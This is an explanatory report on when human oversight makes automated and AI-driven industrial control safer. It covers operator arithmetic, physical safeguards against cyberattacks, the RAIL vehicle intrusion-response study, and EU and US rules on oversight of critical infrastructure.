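These results may not carry over well to real plants. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human factors in complex work, have reservations about using such data to predict performance in complicated systems, which they regard as essentially unpredictable. Participants are also often inexperienced. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), 92 people with an average age of 25, mainly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with different levels of alarm and AI support.

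Doctors may also add little to a capable AI system, or even worsen its results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 physicians work through cases and randomly gave some of them access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The cases were tidy written summaries, which probably suited the model better than a ward would, but models have improved a great deal since.

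At Three Mile Island, human intervention was harmful. The journalist Mike Gray later said that if the operators had left the pumps running, "the plant would have saved itself".

A rough calculation can show whether a person does more harm than good. Suppose an automatic system makes one dangerous decision in 10,000, and its operator catches half of such decisions. The operator also wrongly overrides one good decision in 1,000, and one in 100 of those overrides is dangerous. Per million decisions, the operator prevents about 50 dangerous outcomes and causes about 10.

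If the automation becomes ten times more reliable, the same operator prevents only 5 and still causes 10, so the system would be safer without them. If attackers then add 20 dangerous commands per million, an operator who catches half of those as well prevents 15 in total and makes the system safer again. An operator whom the attackers completely deceive still prevents 5 and causes 10, so the system would still be safer without them.

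The balance also changes if the operator can only stop the process, not override it in other ways. If a mistaken stop is dangerous one time in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the operator causes 1 dangerous outcome per million decisions instead of 10. The operator is then worth having even with the more reliable automation and no attacks.

### When oversight is worth having

The evidence suggests that, to help, a person in the loop needs enough time to act, including time to understand a process they have not been following. They need information that an attacker cannot falsify along with the display, and a separate way to confirm unusual instructions. They also need authority to stop the process without asking permission or fearing punishment for a false alarm. That authority should not extend to switching off safety equipment on their own judgement, as the operators did at Three Mile Island.

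The fourth condition is practice. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or using a simulator where that is impractical. She warns against making the real automation fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Airports keep baggage screeners alert without this problem by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures. A plant could similarly insert marked test recommendations that the controller would never carry out.

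Finally, each person must supervise few enough systems to give each one adequate attention. If any one of the five conditions fails, the others can become useless. If each holds 80% of the time, independently of the rest, all five hold together 33% of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). For oversight to work 90% of the time, as assumed in the vessel calculation, each condition would have to hold about 98% of the time.

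### A control-room operator

An operator in charge of petrol tanks can meet these conditions, but will not always do so. If the same tank has a single alarm that sounds after 5 minutes, and closing the valve takes 10, the operator has 15 minutes to work out what is wrong. That is the shortest time Bainbridge gives for building up a picture of a process. It should be enough for someone who has followed the filling from the start, but may not be for someone who has just returned from another job.

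The task would be easier if the operator had a simple rule to stop the transfer whenever the separate gauge and the display disagree, and to investigate afterwards. The operator would not need to diagnose the fault or decide whether it was an attack before acting. A mistaken stop delays a delivery, which is far less harmful than an explosion, so the owner should accept a fair number of mistaken stops.

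One person can still protect only a limited number of tanks. If an attacker starts overfilling four tanks at once and the operator needs 10 minutes to close each valve in person, the operator can close only two before the others overflow. The owner would need more staff, or a way to stop all the transfers at once without relying on the compromised network.

### A remote supervisor of 20 vehicles

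The same arrangement offers much less protection on the road. Suppose one person supervises 20 driverless cars by video, looking at each for three seconds in turn, so they check each car once a minute. An attack makes one car speed towards stationary traffic four seconds away, and the supervisor needs 2.5 seconds to understand the danger and apply the brakes. To prevent a crash, they must already be looking at that car or turn to it within 1.5 seconds. The chance of this is at most 4.5 in 60, or 7.5%, before allowing for network delay.

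Reducing the number of cars to five would raise the supervisor's chance of success to only 30%. They would also be watching video in which almost nothing goes wrong, possibly for hours. Practice in a simulator might save a fraction of a second, but it would not make the supervisor look at the right screen.

A supervisor has time to help when danger develops more slowly. If a car stops on a level crossing five minutes before a train is due, the supervisor will see it within a minute and have four minutes left to move it or call the railway. But the supervisor can fall behind when many cars need help at once, as in the San Francisco power cut. If all 20 cars stop together and each needs a minute of help, the last one waits 19 minutes.

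A supervisor can also notice a pattern that can't be seen from inside any one car. If three cars brake for no reason within a minute, the supervisor may suspect an attack and order the other 17 to pull over before it reaches them. The supervisor would need the authority to stop all the cars at once and a link to them that the attacker does not control.

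## What protects people when no one can react in time?

A supervisor watching 20 driverless cars has at most a 7.5% chance of stopping one that is four seconds from a crash. In cases like this, people have to rely on equipment that acts by itself, but an attacker may be able to take over that equipment too. The most dependable safeguards work without a network or software. Safeguards that need either one are cheaper to add and easier to adjust, but also easier for an attacker to disable.

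### Starting from the accident

Idaho National Laboratory, a research centre of the US Department of Energy, promotes cyber-informed engineering, a method that starts from the accident engineers want to prevent. *Cyber-Informed Engineering Notes Workbook* (Wright and Lampe, 2024) divides the method into 12 principles. Under the first, a team lists the worst things its system could do, such as burst a pressure vessel, and ranks them by severity before asking how an attacker could cause them.

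The team doesn't need to estimate the chance of an attack at this first stage. This is an advantage over layer of protection analysis, where the attack rate was the least certain number.

The second principle is to look for physical controls that would prevent the accident or make it less severe. *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation* (Lampe and Gold, 2025) describes three ways to use them. At the drinking-water tank, a float switch could replace the controller and run the pump by itself. It could instead work alongside the controller, so that the pump runs only when both switch it on. Or it could act only when the water reaches a set limit, like the tank's backup switch at 4.8 metres.

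Engineers can also choose simpler equipment. Many modern motor drives take their settings from a software tool, which an attacker might misuse. Lampe and Gold suggest considering a drive with small physical switches for its settings, or a basic motor starter. The owner would lose remote configuration and, with a basic starter, perhaps some energy efficiency.

The main difficulty is scaling these controls, because engineers usually have to design them for one particular process. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* describes the method as a complement to existing cybersecurity standards, so it doesn't replace ordinary security.

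### Relief valves, cut-outs and separate safety systems

A spring-loaded relief valve can stop a vessel from bursting whatever the controller does, because no command can keep the valve shut. The owner has to test it regularly and provide somewhere safe for the contents to go, since vented toxic gas could injure people nearby. The valve can fail if it corrodes, if it is too small for the pressure an attacker creates, or if someone forgets to reopen another valve beneath it.

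A hardwired cut-out, such as the tank's backup switch, disconnects a heater or motor when a temperature, level or position passes a fixed limit. It is usually cheap, but nobody can adjust it remotely, and a technician may have to visit the site to reset it. Its contacts can stick together, and staff may bypass it if it keeps interrupting their work for no good reason.

Some dangers appear only in a combination of readings, such as a high temperature with a low flow of coolant. A safety instrumented system can respond to these, but it runs on software that attackers can reach, as they did with the Triton malware. Putting the system on its own network forces an attacker to find a second way in. The owner pays for extra sensors, valves and engineering computers, and staff lose some of the convenience of a single display. The separation fails if someone later joins the two networks or services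 both with the same infected laptop.

### Sensors that fail in different ways

A safety system with three sensors can act when any two of them agree. If each gives a wrong reading 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,400. Lampe and Gold recommend this kind of voting because it can also reveal unusual activity early. But if all three sensors send their readings over one network, an attacker on that network may be able to falsify them together.

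Readings are harder to falsify when the sensors work in different ways. At the tank, a float could measure the depth, a gauge at the bottom could measure the pressure, and a meter could count the water flowing in and out. An attacker would have to falsify all three readings so that they matched. But the owner has to maintain more instruments and investigate more mismatches, most of which will come from wear or poor calibration.

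When two sensors disagree, a system with no others can detect that one is wrong but not which one. Boeing's redesigned MCAS switches itself off in that case, which is reasonable because pilots can fly without it. But a ship still needs a position fix. The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026), from the security vendor Waterfall Security Solutions, recommends several independent checks on inputs such as GPS, after ships were misdirected in 2025. Radar would help, but a second GPS receiver on the same ship would add little because one false signal could mislead both.

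### Limits on commands

A value limit rejects a command outside a fixed range, and a rate limit restricts how fast a setting can change. Michael Hoffman, the SANS author, recommends both between an AI system and a controller. According to Help Net Security, Hoffman wants plants to check AI-generated setpoints against the equipment's specifications, as control systems already do with operators' input. The further checks should:

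- reject values outside the equipment's limits
- cap how fast values can change
- flag anything outside the normal operating range
- require a person to sign off on safety-related changes.

The first two work without a person. They cost little if the controller already supports them, but they can hinder staff who need to change a setting quickly in an emergency. One solution is to limit only changes that increase the danger. For example, the tank's controller could let the upper setpoint rise by at most 10 centimetres an hour but fall immediately.

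If an AI system sends 10,000 setpoints a year and the check wrongly flags 1% of them, staff have to investigate about 100 false alarms. They may start to dismiss alarms, especially if they have never seen a real one.

An attacker can also combine commands that are each within their limits. The highest permitted heat may be safe while the pressure vessel's outlet is open, and closing the outlet may be safe while the heat is off, but doing both at once could be dangerous. Engineers can write rules for the combinations they anticipate.

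### One-way links and the switch on the controller

A one-way data link lets a plant send out readings without letting anything back in. It can have a light source at the sending end and only a detector at the receiving end, so no signal can travel the other way. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends one-way transfer where plant data has to reach business networks, so that an AI system there does not become a permanent route for attackers.

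The drawback is that the AI system can no longer change anything in the plant. An operator has to read its recommendation and type in the new setpoint, so control is human-in-the-loop rather than fully automated. The link also blocks only attacks that would come through it. An attacker could still get in through a modem, a USB drive or a maintenance laptop, or corrupt the recommendation that the operator types in.

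Many controllers have a physical mode switch that, in the "run" position, prevents anyone from changing the program over the network. Staff then have to go to the controller for every update. If a company has 40 pumping stations and each visit takes an hour, one update takes 40 hours. The switch gives no protection if staff leave it in the programming position, as someone did at the plant that Triton hit.

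The FBI and its partner agencies warn that turning the switch to "run" locks in whatever program the controller already has, even if an attacker has altered it. Staff should first compare the program with a copy they know to be good, and check their backups for malicious changes before restoring them.

A locked program can still accept ordinary commands and settings, so the switch probably would not have stopped the French refrigerator attack. The controllers in that attack appear to have run their normal programs with dangerous settings.

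### A cold store told to keep heating

Suppose a cold store keeps frozen food at −20°C, and its controller runs a defrost heater for up to 30 minutes at a time. One night, an attacker sends a command to raise the room's target temperature to 50°C and keep the heater on indefinitely.

The controller's value limit blocks any target above −15°C and any heating period longer than 30 minutes. The controller therefore rejects both parts of the command, and the food stays frozen. A more careful attacker could request 30 minutes of heat repeatedly, so the controller also needs a limit on total heating, such as two hours a day.

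A rate limit by itself is much weaker. If the target can rise by only 2°C an hour, it reaches −8°C after six hours instead of 50°C, which gives the morning staff a chance to notice. But the limit doesn't stop the order to keep the heater on. A heater that is either on or off has no gradual change to limit, so the room warms up anyway.

A separate thermostat in the heater's power supply cuts the heat when the room reaches −10°C. A second cut-out on the heater itself would protect better against fire, because the heater can get dangerously hot before the room does. Neither device saves the food if the attacker has also turned off the cooling. If the room then gains 1°C an hour through its walls, it warms from −10°C to 0°C in ten hours. An owner who mainly wants to prevent fires may be satisfied with the cut-outs, but one who stores blood plasma would also want a backup thermostat that can start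 the cooling.

Finally, the controller may hold any unusual heating command until a technician approves it. If the technician is asleep, the command is not carried out and the food stays frozen. Approval can therefore protect a fast process as well as a slow one, provided that the controller never carries out a held command without it. It fails if the technician approves a harmful command by mistake, and it is unsuitable for commands that must take effect quickly to keep people safe.

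The attacker may instead replace the controller's software, which removes every safeguard that was part of it.

| Safeguard | Against the false command | After the attacker replaces the software |
|---|---|---|
| Value limit in the controller | Rejects both parts | Gone |
| Rate limit in the controller | Slows the change in target but does not stop the heater | Gone |
| Separate thermostat in the heater's power supply | Cuts the heat at −10°C | Still works |
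| Human approval in the controller | Blocks the command until someone approves it | Gone |

The owner could move the limits and the approval step to a separate device between the network and the controller. That device would still block false commands from outside, but the new software can turn on the heater without one. A safeguard can stop the software only if it sits between the controller and the heater, as the thermostat does. A mode switch set to "run" might have prevented the original software from being replaced.

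Restoring the original software may not be enough either, because it can delete the attacker's changes but leave open the route the attacker used. menow.fr's *Frigos piratés dans les supermarchés* (2026) reports that after the French attack, the national cyber response team, CERT-FR, told owners to check their defrost schedules and remove direct internet access.

Software updates may not have prevented that attack. The manufacturer, Danfoss, had released fixes for weaknesses in some of its controllers, but no public evidence showed that the attackers had used them, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Une cyberattaque contre les systèmes frigorifiques paralyse des centaines de supermarchés français* (2026). A separate thermostat would have protected against the heating either way.

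### A simpler driver in reserve

Engineers can equip a car with a run-time monitor, a program that checks what the main driving system is doing and hands control to a simpler fallback if that system becomes dangerous. The fallback might only be able to brake the car in its lane or pull over. Because it does so little, engineers can test it much more thoroughly than the main system.

A monitor's main advantage is speed. In the earlier example, a driver travelling at 30 metres a second could not stop in time for a lorry 100 metres away. If a monitor reacts in 0.1 seconds instead of the driver's 1.5, the car travels 3 metres before braking and another 64 while stopping, which leaves 33 metres to spare. If the lorry is only 40 metres away, the car still hits it, but at about 20 metres a second instead of 30.

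These figures assume that the monitor can detect the lorry. If it uses the same falsified sensor data as the main system, it will miss the lorry too. If it runs on the same computer, an attacker may be able to disable both. The monitor should therefore have its own sensor and its own connection to the brakes. It also has to avoid braking for harmless objects, since a sudden stop on a motorway can cause a crash behind the car.

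Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a more elaborate version called RAIL. It watches for three signs of trouble: the car is not following its planned curve, a collision is close, or the readings from its laser sensor look unusual. Each sign gets a score from 0 to 1, and RAIL combines them into a single risk score:

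risk = 1 − (1 − 0.3 × steering) × (1 − 0.4 × collision) × (1 − 0.3 × laser)

If the steering score is 0.9 and the other two are 0.1, the risk is about 0.32. RAIL intervenes when the risk is above 0.3, so it would narrowly intervene here. If the other two scores were zero, even a steering score of 1 would give a risk of exactly 0.3, and RAIL would not intervene.

RAIL then blends the driving system's action with a safer one instead of switching over completely. For example, if the driving system's action is to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the safer action is to brake at 4, and RAIL gives the safer action 75% of the weight, the car brakes at 2.5. RAIL learns from experience which safer action to choose, and a person can override it at any time. Blending gives a smoother response than an emergency stop, but a fallback that learns is harder to verify than one that only brakes.

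Wasif and colleagues compared RAIL with three other systems in a driving simulator. PPO learns by trial and error, while HACO and HAIM also learn from human guidance. One attack distorted the steering or acceleration commands in five-second bursts, and the other made the laser sensor detect an obstacle that did not exist. The table gives the share of trips that the car completed without crashing or leaving the road, and the share in which a person took over.

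| System | Completed, false commands | Person took over, false commands | Completed, phantom obstacle | Person took over, phantom obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| HACO | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| HAIM | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| RAIL | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.03 |

RAIL did best on every measure, and its clearest improvement was that it needed a person less often. Its lead over HAIM in completed trips under attack was only 0.03 or 0.06, which could be partly chance, because RAIL's completion rate without an attack was 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.07 between training runs.

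Wasif and colleagues also report that the false commands led to a crash or a car leaving the road in 75% of HACO's attacked trips, but that HACO completed 58% of its trips safely. These shares add up to more than 100%, so they cannot describe the same set of trips, which makes the result hard to interpret.

RAIL reduces a remote supervisor's work, but it still needed a person in 37% of trips with false commands. If an attack hit all 20 of a supervisor's cars, about seven would need someone to take over quickly, possibly within seconds of each other.

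Real roads would also be much harder than the simulator, where the car averaged about 23 km/h. In a second simulator, RAIL completed only 41% of its trips even without an attack, though it had less training there. The false commands also passed through RAIL's safety layer, which could correct them. An attacker who could send commands directly to the steering, or replace the safety layer's software, would avoid that correction. Wasif and colleagues leave tests on vehicle hardware to future work.

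### When the safe state is the attacker's aim

A safeguard that stops a machine whenever something looks wrong gives an attacker an easy way to stop it. The people who halted trains in Poland only had to send a false emergency signal. In a factory, an attacker might change a setpoint so quickly that the safety system shuts down production. A shutdown is much better than an explosion, but it can still harm people who depend on the service, and restarting is one of the more dangerous operations at a large chemical plant.

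The voting rule for a safety system's sensors determines whether it is easier for an attacker to force a shutdown or to hide a real danger. Suppose the system has three sensors. If any one of them can trigger a shutdown, an attacker has to falsify one to force a shutdown but all three to hide a danger. If all three must agree, an attacker can hide the danger by falsifying one. If two must agree, either attack requires two false readings. Letting any one sensor stop the flow makes sense for a petrol tank, where stopping it does little harm. A hospital ventilator cannot safely shut down, so its designers need a way to keep the patient breathing when the sensors disagree.

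A system can sometimes fall back in stages instead of stopping. CISA recommends that plants be able to return from AI to conventional automation or manual control, and that they set thresholds in advance for doing so. At the drinking-water tank, the controller could ignore the forecasting program and go back to its old setpoints, so the town would still have water. This works only if the conventional automation is still in place and the attacker has not altered it.

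The safety response may also give the attacker new opportunities. *Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) modelled a simulated chemical plant with 32 possible faults and about 190 steps in its safety procedures. The researchers used planning software to search for ways an attacker already inside the office network could cause the worst accident. The software found none when the model contained only attacks and equipment faults, but it found one when they added the safety procedures. A step that operators were supposed to take after a fault temporarily exposed equipment that the attacker could not reach before.

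In Podder and colleagues' model, isolating the exposed equipment or adding security controls blocked the path while leaving the procedure in place, and they do not conclude that operators should skip the step. Plants could look for similar problems by listing everything their emergency procedures connect, switch on or unlock. A spring-loaded relief valve doesn't create this kind of exposure because it can open without anyone connecting anything.

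The researchers reproduced the sequence on a test bench with a simulated process, not in a working plant. Their method shows whether a sequence is possible under the model's assumptions, but not how likely it is. It also relies on experts to describe the faults and procedures correctly, so any path they leave out of the model will not appear in the results.

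## What human oversight do regulators require in industry and infrastructure?

No general rule in the European Union or the United States requires a person to approve each command to a valve, pump or heater. Most binding rules instead require that trained people can step in, or that the owner has a plan for keeping the service going. A few require equipment to act before a person could. The most detailed European rule on human oversight, Article 14 of the AI Act, is already law, but nobody has to comply with it until December 2027.

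### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system, but the provider can leave some measures to the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists five things the system must enable those people to do. The right-hand column applies them to the program that forecasts demand and changes the setpoint at the drinking-water tank, assuming the program counts as high-risk.

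| What the person must be able to do | At the tank |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Know that its forecasts are poor on public holidays, and notice an odd setpoint |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a year of sensible setpoints does not guarantee the next one |
| Interpret the output correctly | Distinguish a forecast from a measured depth |
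| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Change the upper setpoint back from 4.5 metres to 4 |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Switch off the program and let the controller use its old setpoints |

None of this requires approval in advance. The program may change the setpoint by itself as long as someone can notice and reverse the change, so a human on the loop is enough. The article requires people to confirm individual decisions only when an AI system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. At least two competent people must then separately verify the match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. The legislators evidently considered mandatory approval and chose not to extend it to physical equipment.

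Oversight measures only have to be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It is therefore unclear whether an owner could run the system at an unstaffed station and have someone read its log the next morning. If a tank at the station can overflow within an hour, a morning check is hard to call effective oversight, but no court has had to decide the question.

Article 14 also leaves out several things that people need to stop an attack. It sets no minimum response time, no limit on how many systems one person may supervise, and no requirement for a source of information outside the AI system, such as a separate gauge. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, which helps with some of the failures described earlier but not with a falsified display.

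### Article 15 and attackers

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must guard against corrupted training data and inputs designed to make the model err. A false depth reading crafted to make the forecasting program raise the setpoint could be such an input.

The article also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this, but does not require them. The relief valve and the separate thermostat described earlier would fit this part of the Act well, but they too are optional.

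### Which infrastructure systems are high-risk?

An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because Annex III of the Act lists its use. The list includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, an AI system in critical infrastructure is high-risk only if the organisation using it is also a "critical entity" that its government has designated under a separate directive, according to a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald (*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, 2026). The same system could therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at a smaller one nearby. Companies do not have to tell their suppliers that they have been designated, so a supplier may not know which of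 its customers' systems are covered unless the purchase contract requires compliance.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples from the draft:

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | AI that adjusts traffic lights | AI that analyses traffic flow but changes nothing |
| Water | AI pressure sensor; AI that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water | No example |
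| Gas | No example | AI that predicts pipeline maintenance, where separate safety systems still work |
| Electricity | AI that detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | AI that warns staff of possible outages |

The two electricity examples are hard to tell apart. In both, software finds something unusual and a person decides what to do. The European Commission excludes the outage warning partly because it only adds to the operator's options and a false warning does not itself cause an outage. But the operator may respond by switching loads, and an attacker could exploit that response. People often accept wrong advice from software, so a person's presence is a weak reason to exempt the software from rules meant to counter automation bias.

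The forecasting program at the tank is also a borderline case. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law, narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The regulation's preamble excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or better performance. A provider could therefore argue that the program is excluded because it is meant only to save electricity.

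That description might not be enough, though, because the second part of the definition still covers any component whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. If a wrong setpoint could flood the electrical room next to the tank, the program might qualify whatever the provider intended. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) came out before the amendment and are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

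Most of the equipment in the attacks described earlier would not count as AI under the Act. Its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, as the program in an ordinary controller does. The French refrigerators were following such rules when they heated up. The US and Australian agencies define AI more broadly, but their definition has no legal force.

### When the duties start

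The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including water and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same model, including those sold later. A company that sells the first unit of an AI controller in November 2027 can sell an identical one in 2032 without meeting the new duties. If that unit lasts 15 years, it could still be running a pumping station in 2047. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Whether a town's water company counts as a public authority may depend on how the country organises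 its water supply.

An owner who wants to keep the exemption has a reason to avoid significant design changes, possibly including ones that would make the system safer.

### Machinery, connected products and networks

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies to new machines from 20 January 2027 and covers ordinary automation as well as AI. Its safety requirements address the problems in this field more directly than most of the AI Act does. Where the risks warrant it, a machine's control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its safety-critical software, whether legitimate or not. That evidence could help an operator who approved a dangerous command because an attacker had falsified the display.

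Most machines must have an emergency stop. A machine whose behaviour evolves as it learns must be correctable at all times so that it stays safe. Driverless mobile machines, such as some factory vehicles, may also need a remote supervisor, who is allowed only to start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position. This restriction also limits what an intruder could do with the supervisor's account.

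Since the July 2026 amendment, Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, AI in a new machine must meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety rules but not the five-part list in Article 14.

Two other EU laws affect control systems but do not regulate who makes each decision. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including many controllers. Since September 2026, makers have had to report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting. From 11 December 2027, they will also have to sell products with secure default settings, handle weaknesses and protect essential functions even after an incident. An AI provider that meets this law's cybersecurity requirements also satisfies those in Article 15 of the AI Act.

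NIS2, a directive that EU countries had to apply from October 2024, covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, water and health. They must manage cyber risks, report serious incidents and plan for business continuity, but the directive doesn't explicitly require the plan to include manual operation. In the food sector it covers wholesalers and industrial producers, so it wouldn't normally apply to a butcher whose freezers heated up in October 2026.

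### Why the GDPR rarely reaches a valve

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This is narrower than a general right to a human decision, which is how the article is sometimes presented. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. In the first two cases, the person can still insist that a human reviews the decision.

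The GDPR covers only personal data. The water level in a tank is not information about an identifiable person, so an automatic controller that starts a pump is not making a decision about anyone in the legal sense. Article 22 therefore does not apply, even if thousands of people drink the water and a wrong command could poison them.

Article 22 might apply if software cut off a household's water over an unpaid bill, because that decision would use a particular customer's data and seriously affect them. It is less clear whether the article covers an automated insulin pump, which uses a patient's health data to choose a dose that could kill them. Even if it did, the patient could consent to automatic dosing, and a right to have someone review a dose afterwards would not prevent an overdose.

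The GDPR goes further than Article 14 in one respect. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice held that an automated credit score can itself be a decision if a bank relies heavily on it. So a company can't necessarily avoid the GDPR's rule on automated decisions by having someone approve whatever the computer recommends.

### US pipelines: manual operation and fast valves

The US rules for pipeline control rooms come closest to describing what a person needs in order to help. The federal pipeline safety regulator, PHMSA, issued them in 2009, and they bind operators whose staff monitor and control gas or hazardous liquid pipelines from a control room. Among other things, operators must:

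- define when control-room staff have the authority to act, and train them for abnormal conditions
- limit working hours and allow enough time off for eight hours of sleep
- compare the operator display with the equipment in the field after relevant changes
- check each month for safety alarms that someone has disabled or that have sounded falsely
- check each year that staff have enough time to analyse and react to alarms
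- test each year a communication plan for running the pipeline safely by hand.

The time and workload requirement is rare. It effectively makes the timing condition law, although it lets the operator judge how much time is enough. The monthly alarm check would also reveal an alarm that an intruder had switched off, but possibly not until four weeks later, and staff in the French refrigerator attack needed to know within minutes.

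The manual operation test covers the communication plan, so an operator might pass by showing that it can reach crews and tell them what to do, without running the pipeline by hand for two days. Gas distribution companies with fewer than 250,000 customer connections are exempt from most of the listed requirements.

In 2022, the US pipeline regulator, PHMSA, added a rule that allows emergency shutoff without human action. Most new or substantially replaced transmission pipelines at least six inches in diameter must have valves that close remotely or automatically after a rupture. The operator must close them as soon as practicable, and within 30 minutes of identifying the rupture.

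Regulators introduced the 2022 rule because people had been too slow to shut off gas. When a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010, eight people died and the operator took 95 minutes to stop the gas. If staff identify a rupture after 10 minutes and the nearest hand-operated valve is an hour's drive away, gas will feed the fire for at least 70 minutes. In that case, the rule requires the gas to stop within 40 minutes. Operators can seek permission to use a hand-operated valve, but drills must show that crews can close it in time.

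The 2022 rule doesn't require a person to decide when a valve closes. Someone in the control room decides whether to close a remote valve, but an automatic valve closes on its own. Some automatic valves respond to pressure measured on the spot, so they can work without a network and are harder to attack remotely. But automatic valves may close when nothing has ruptured and cut off customers' heating. The 2009 and 2022 rules are compatible, because the fast-closing valve limits the fire and manual operation keeps the rest of the pipeline usable.

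### Water, power and nuclear plants

Federal law requires much less of American water utilities. Those serving more than 3,300 people must assess risks to their computer and automated systems every five years, have an emergency response plan, and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done both. Braham, the Minnesota city whose treatment plant attackers shut down, has about 1,700 residents and falls below the threshold.

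In 2023, the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Several states and water industry groups challenged the requirement in court, and the agency withdrew it within months.

Federal guidelines for state licensing schemes require water plant operating staff to be certified if they make decisions that affect public health through the quality or quantity of water. A certified operator must also be available on every shift, though this can mean reachable by phone. The guidelines date from 1999 and were written for human decision-makers, so it is unclear how they apply when a program chooses the chemical dose.

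Mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid are stricter. Grid operators must have certified staff in their real-time control positions, and most must be able to restore the functions of a lost control centre within about two hours. The standards also require cybersecurity measures and recovery plans. But they require automation where people would be too slow. When the grid's frequency falls dangerously low, automatic equipment must disconnect some customers within seconds to prevent a wider blackout.

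These standards generally do not cover local distribution. The 2015 attack in Ukraine hit regional distribution companies, so in a similar attack in the United States, state rules would apply to much of the affected equipment.

The rules for nuclear plants come closest to requiring a person's consent. Under long-standing Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, a licensed operator must be at the controls whenever a reactor is running, and nobody may use other equipment that could affect the reactor's power without that operator's knowledge and consent. The reactor must still be able to shut itself down automatically, and many plants must have a second, different system in case the first fails. Owners must also protect safety-related computers against cyberattack. In May 2025 the president ordered the commission to revise its regulations wholesale by November 2026, so some of these details may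 change.

Nuclear regulators have combined human control with automation. The operator decides when to raise power, but an emergency shutdown happens without human approval. This arrangement is expensive, and a small water company could not afford to keep a licensed operator at every pump.

US workplace safety law requires chemical plants that handle large amounts of dangerous substances to have written emergency shutdown procedures that make qualified operators responsible for the shutdown. The law doesn't require a person to approve routine commands.

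### Advice on AI in control systems

In December 2025, US, Australian and other agencies jointly issued the most direct official recommendations on AI in industrial control. Besides recommending the limits on active AI control and the non-AI fallback described earlier, they warned that language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions, because they may produce plausible but false information.

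The guidance distinguishes between AI that only makes recommendations and AI that acts on them. A recommendation to replace a pump, for example, can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. If AI updates the control logic itself, the guidance suggests that safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the state of the equipment should trigger human intervention. At the tank, a program might be allowed to move the setpoint between 3.8 and 4.2 metres but need approval to go higher. This seems more practical than requiring approval for every change, since an operator who sees only unusual requests has more time to read them.

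CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend that owners:

- negotiate the right to disable AI features in equipment they buy
- ask vendors to disclose when they learn that an AI feature could act inappropriately
- log the AI's decisions under an identity of its own, so that investigators can distinguish them from a person's.

All of this advice is voluntary, according to the document's disclaimer. The agencies also note that current international AI standards mostly suit office systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial equipment. An owner who wanted to follow the advice exactly would have few detailed standards to test a product against.

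NIST published a draft fourth revision of its guide to OT security on 21 September 2026 and took comments until 30 November, so the 2023 edition was still the final one in early December. The draft adds material on water systems, freight rail, ships, and food and agriculture, and gives more detail on monitoring networks and tracking equipment. NIST's summary of the changes does not mention AI or human approval. The guide is advice for private owners and will remain so once the revision is final. The CI Fortify programme on preparing to disconnect is also advice.

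### What the rules cover and what they miss

| Instrument | Who must comply | When | Approval of each decision? | Ability to intervene? | Fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
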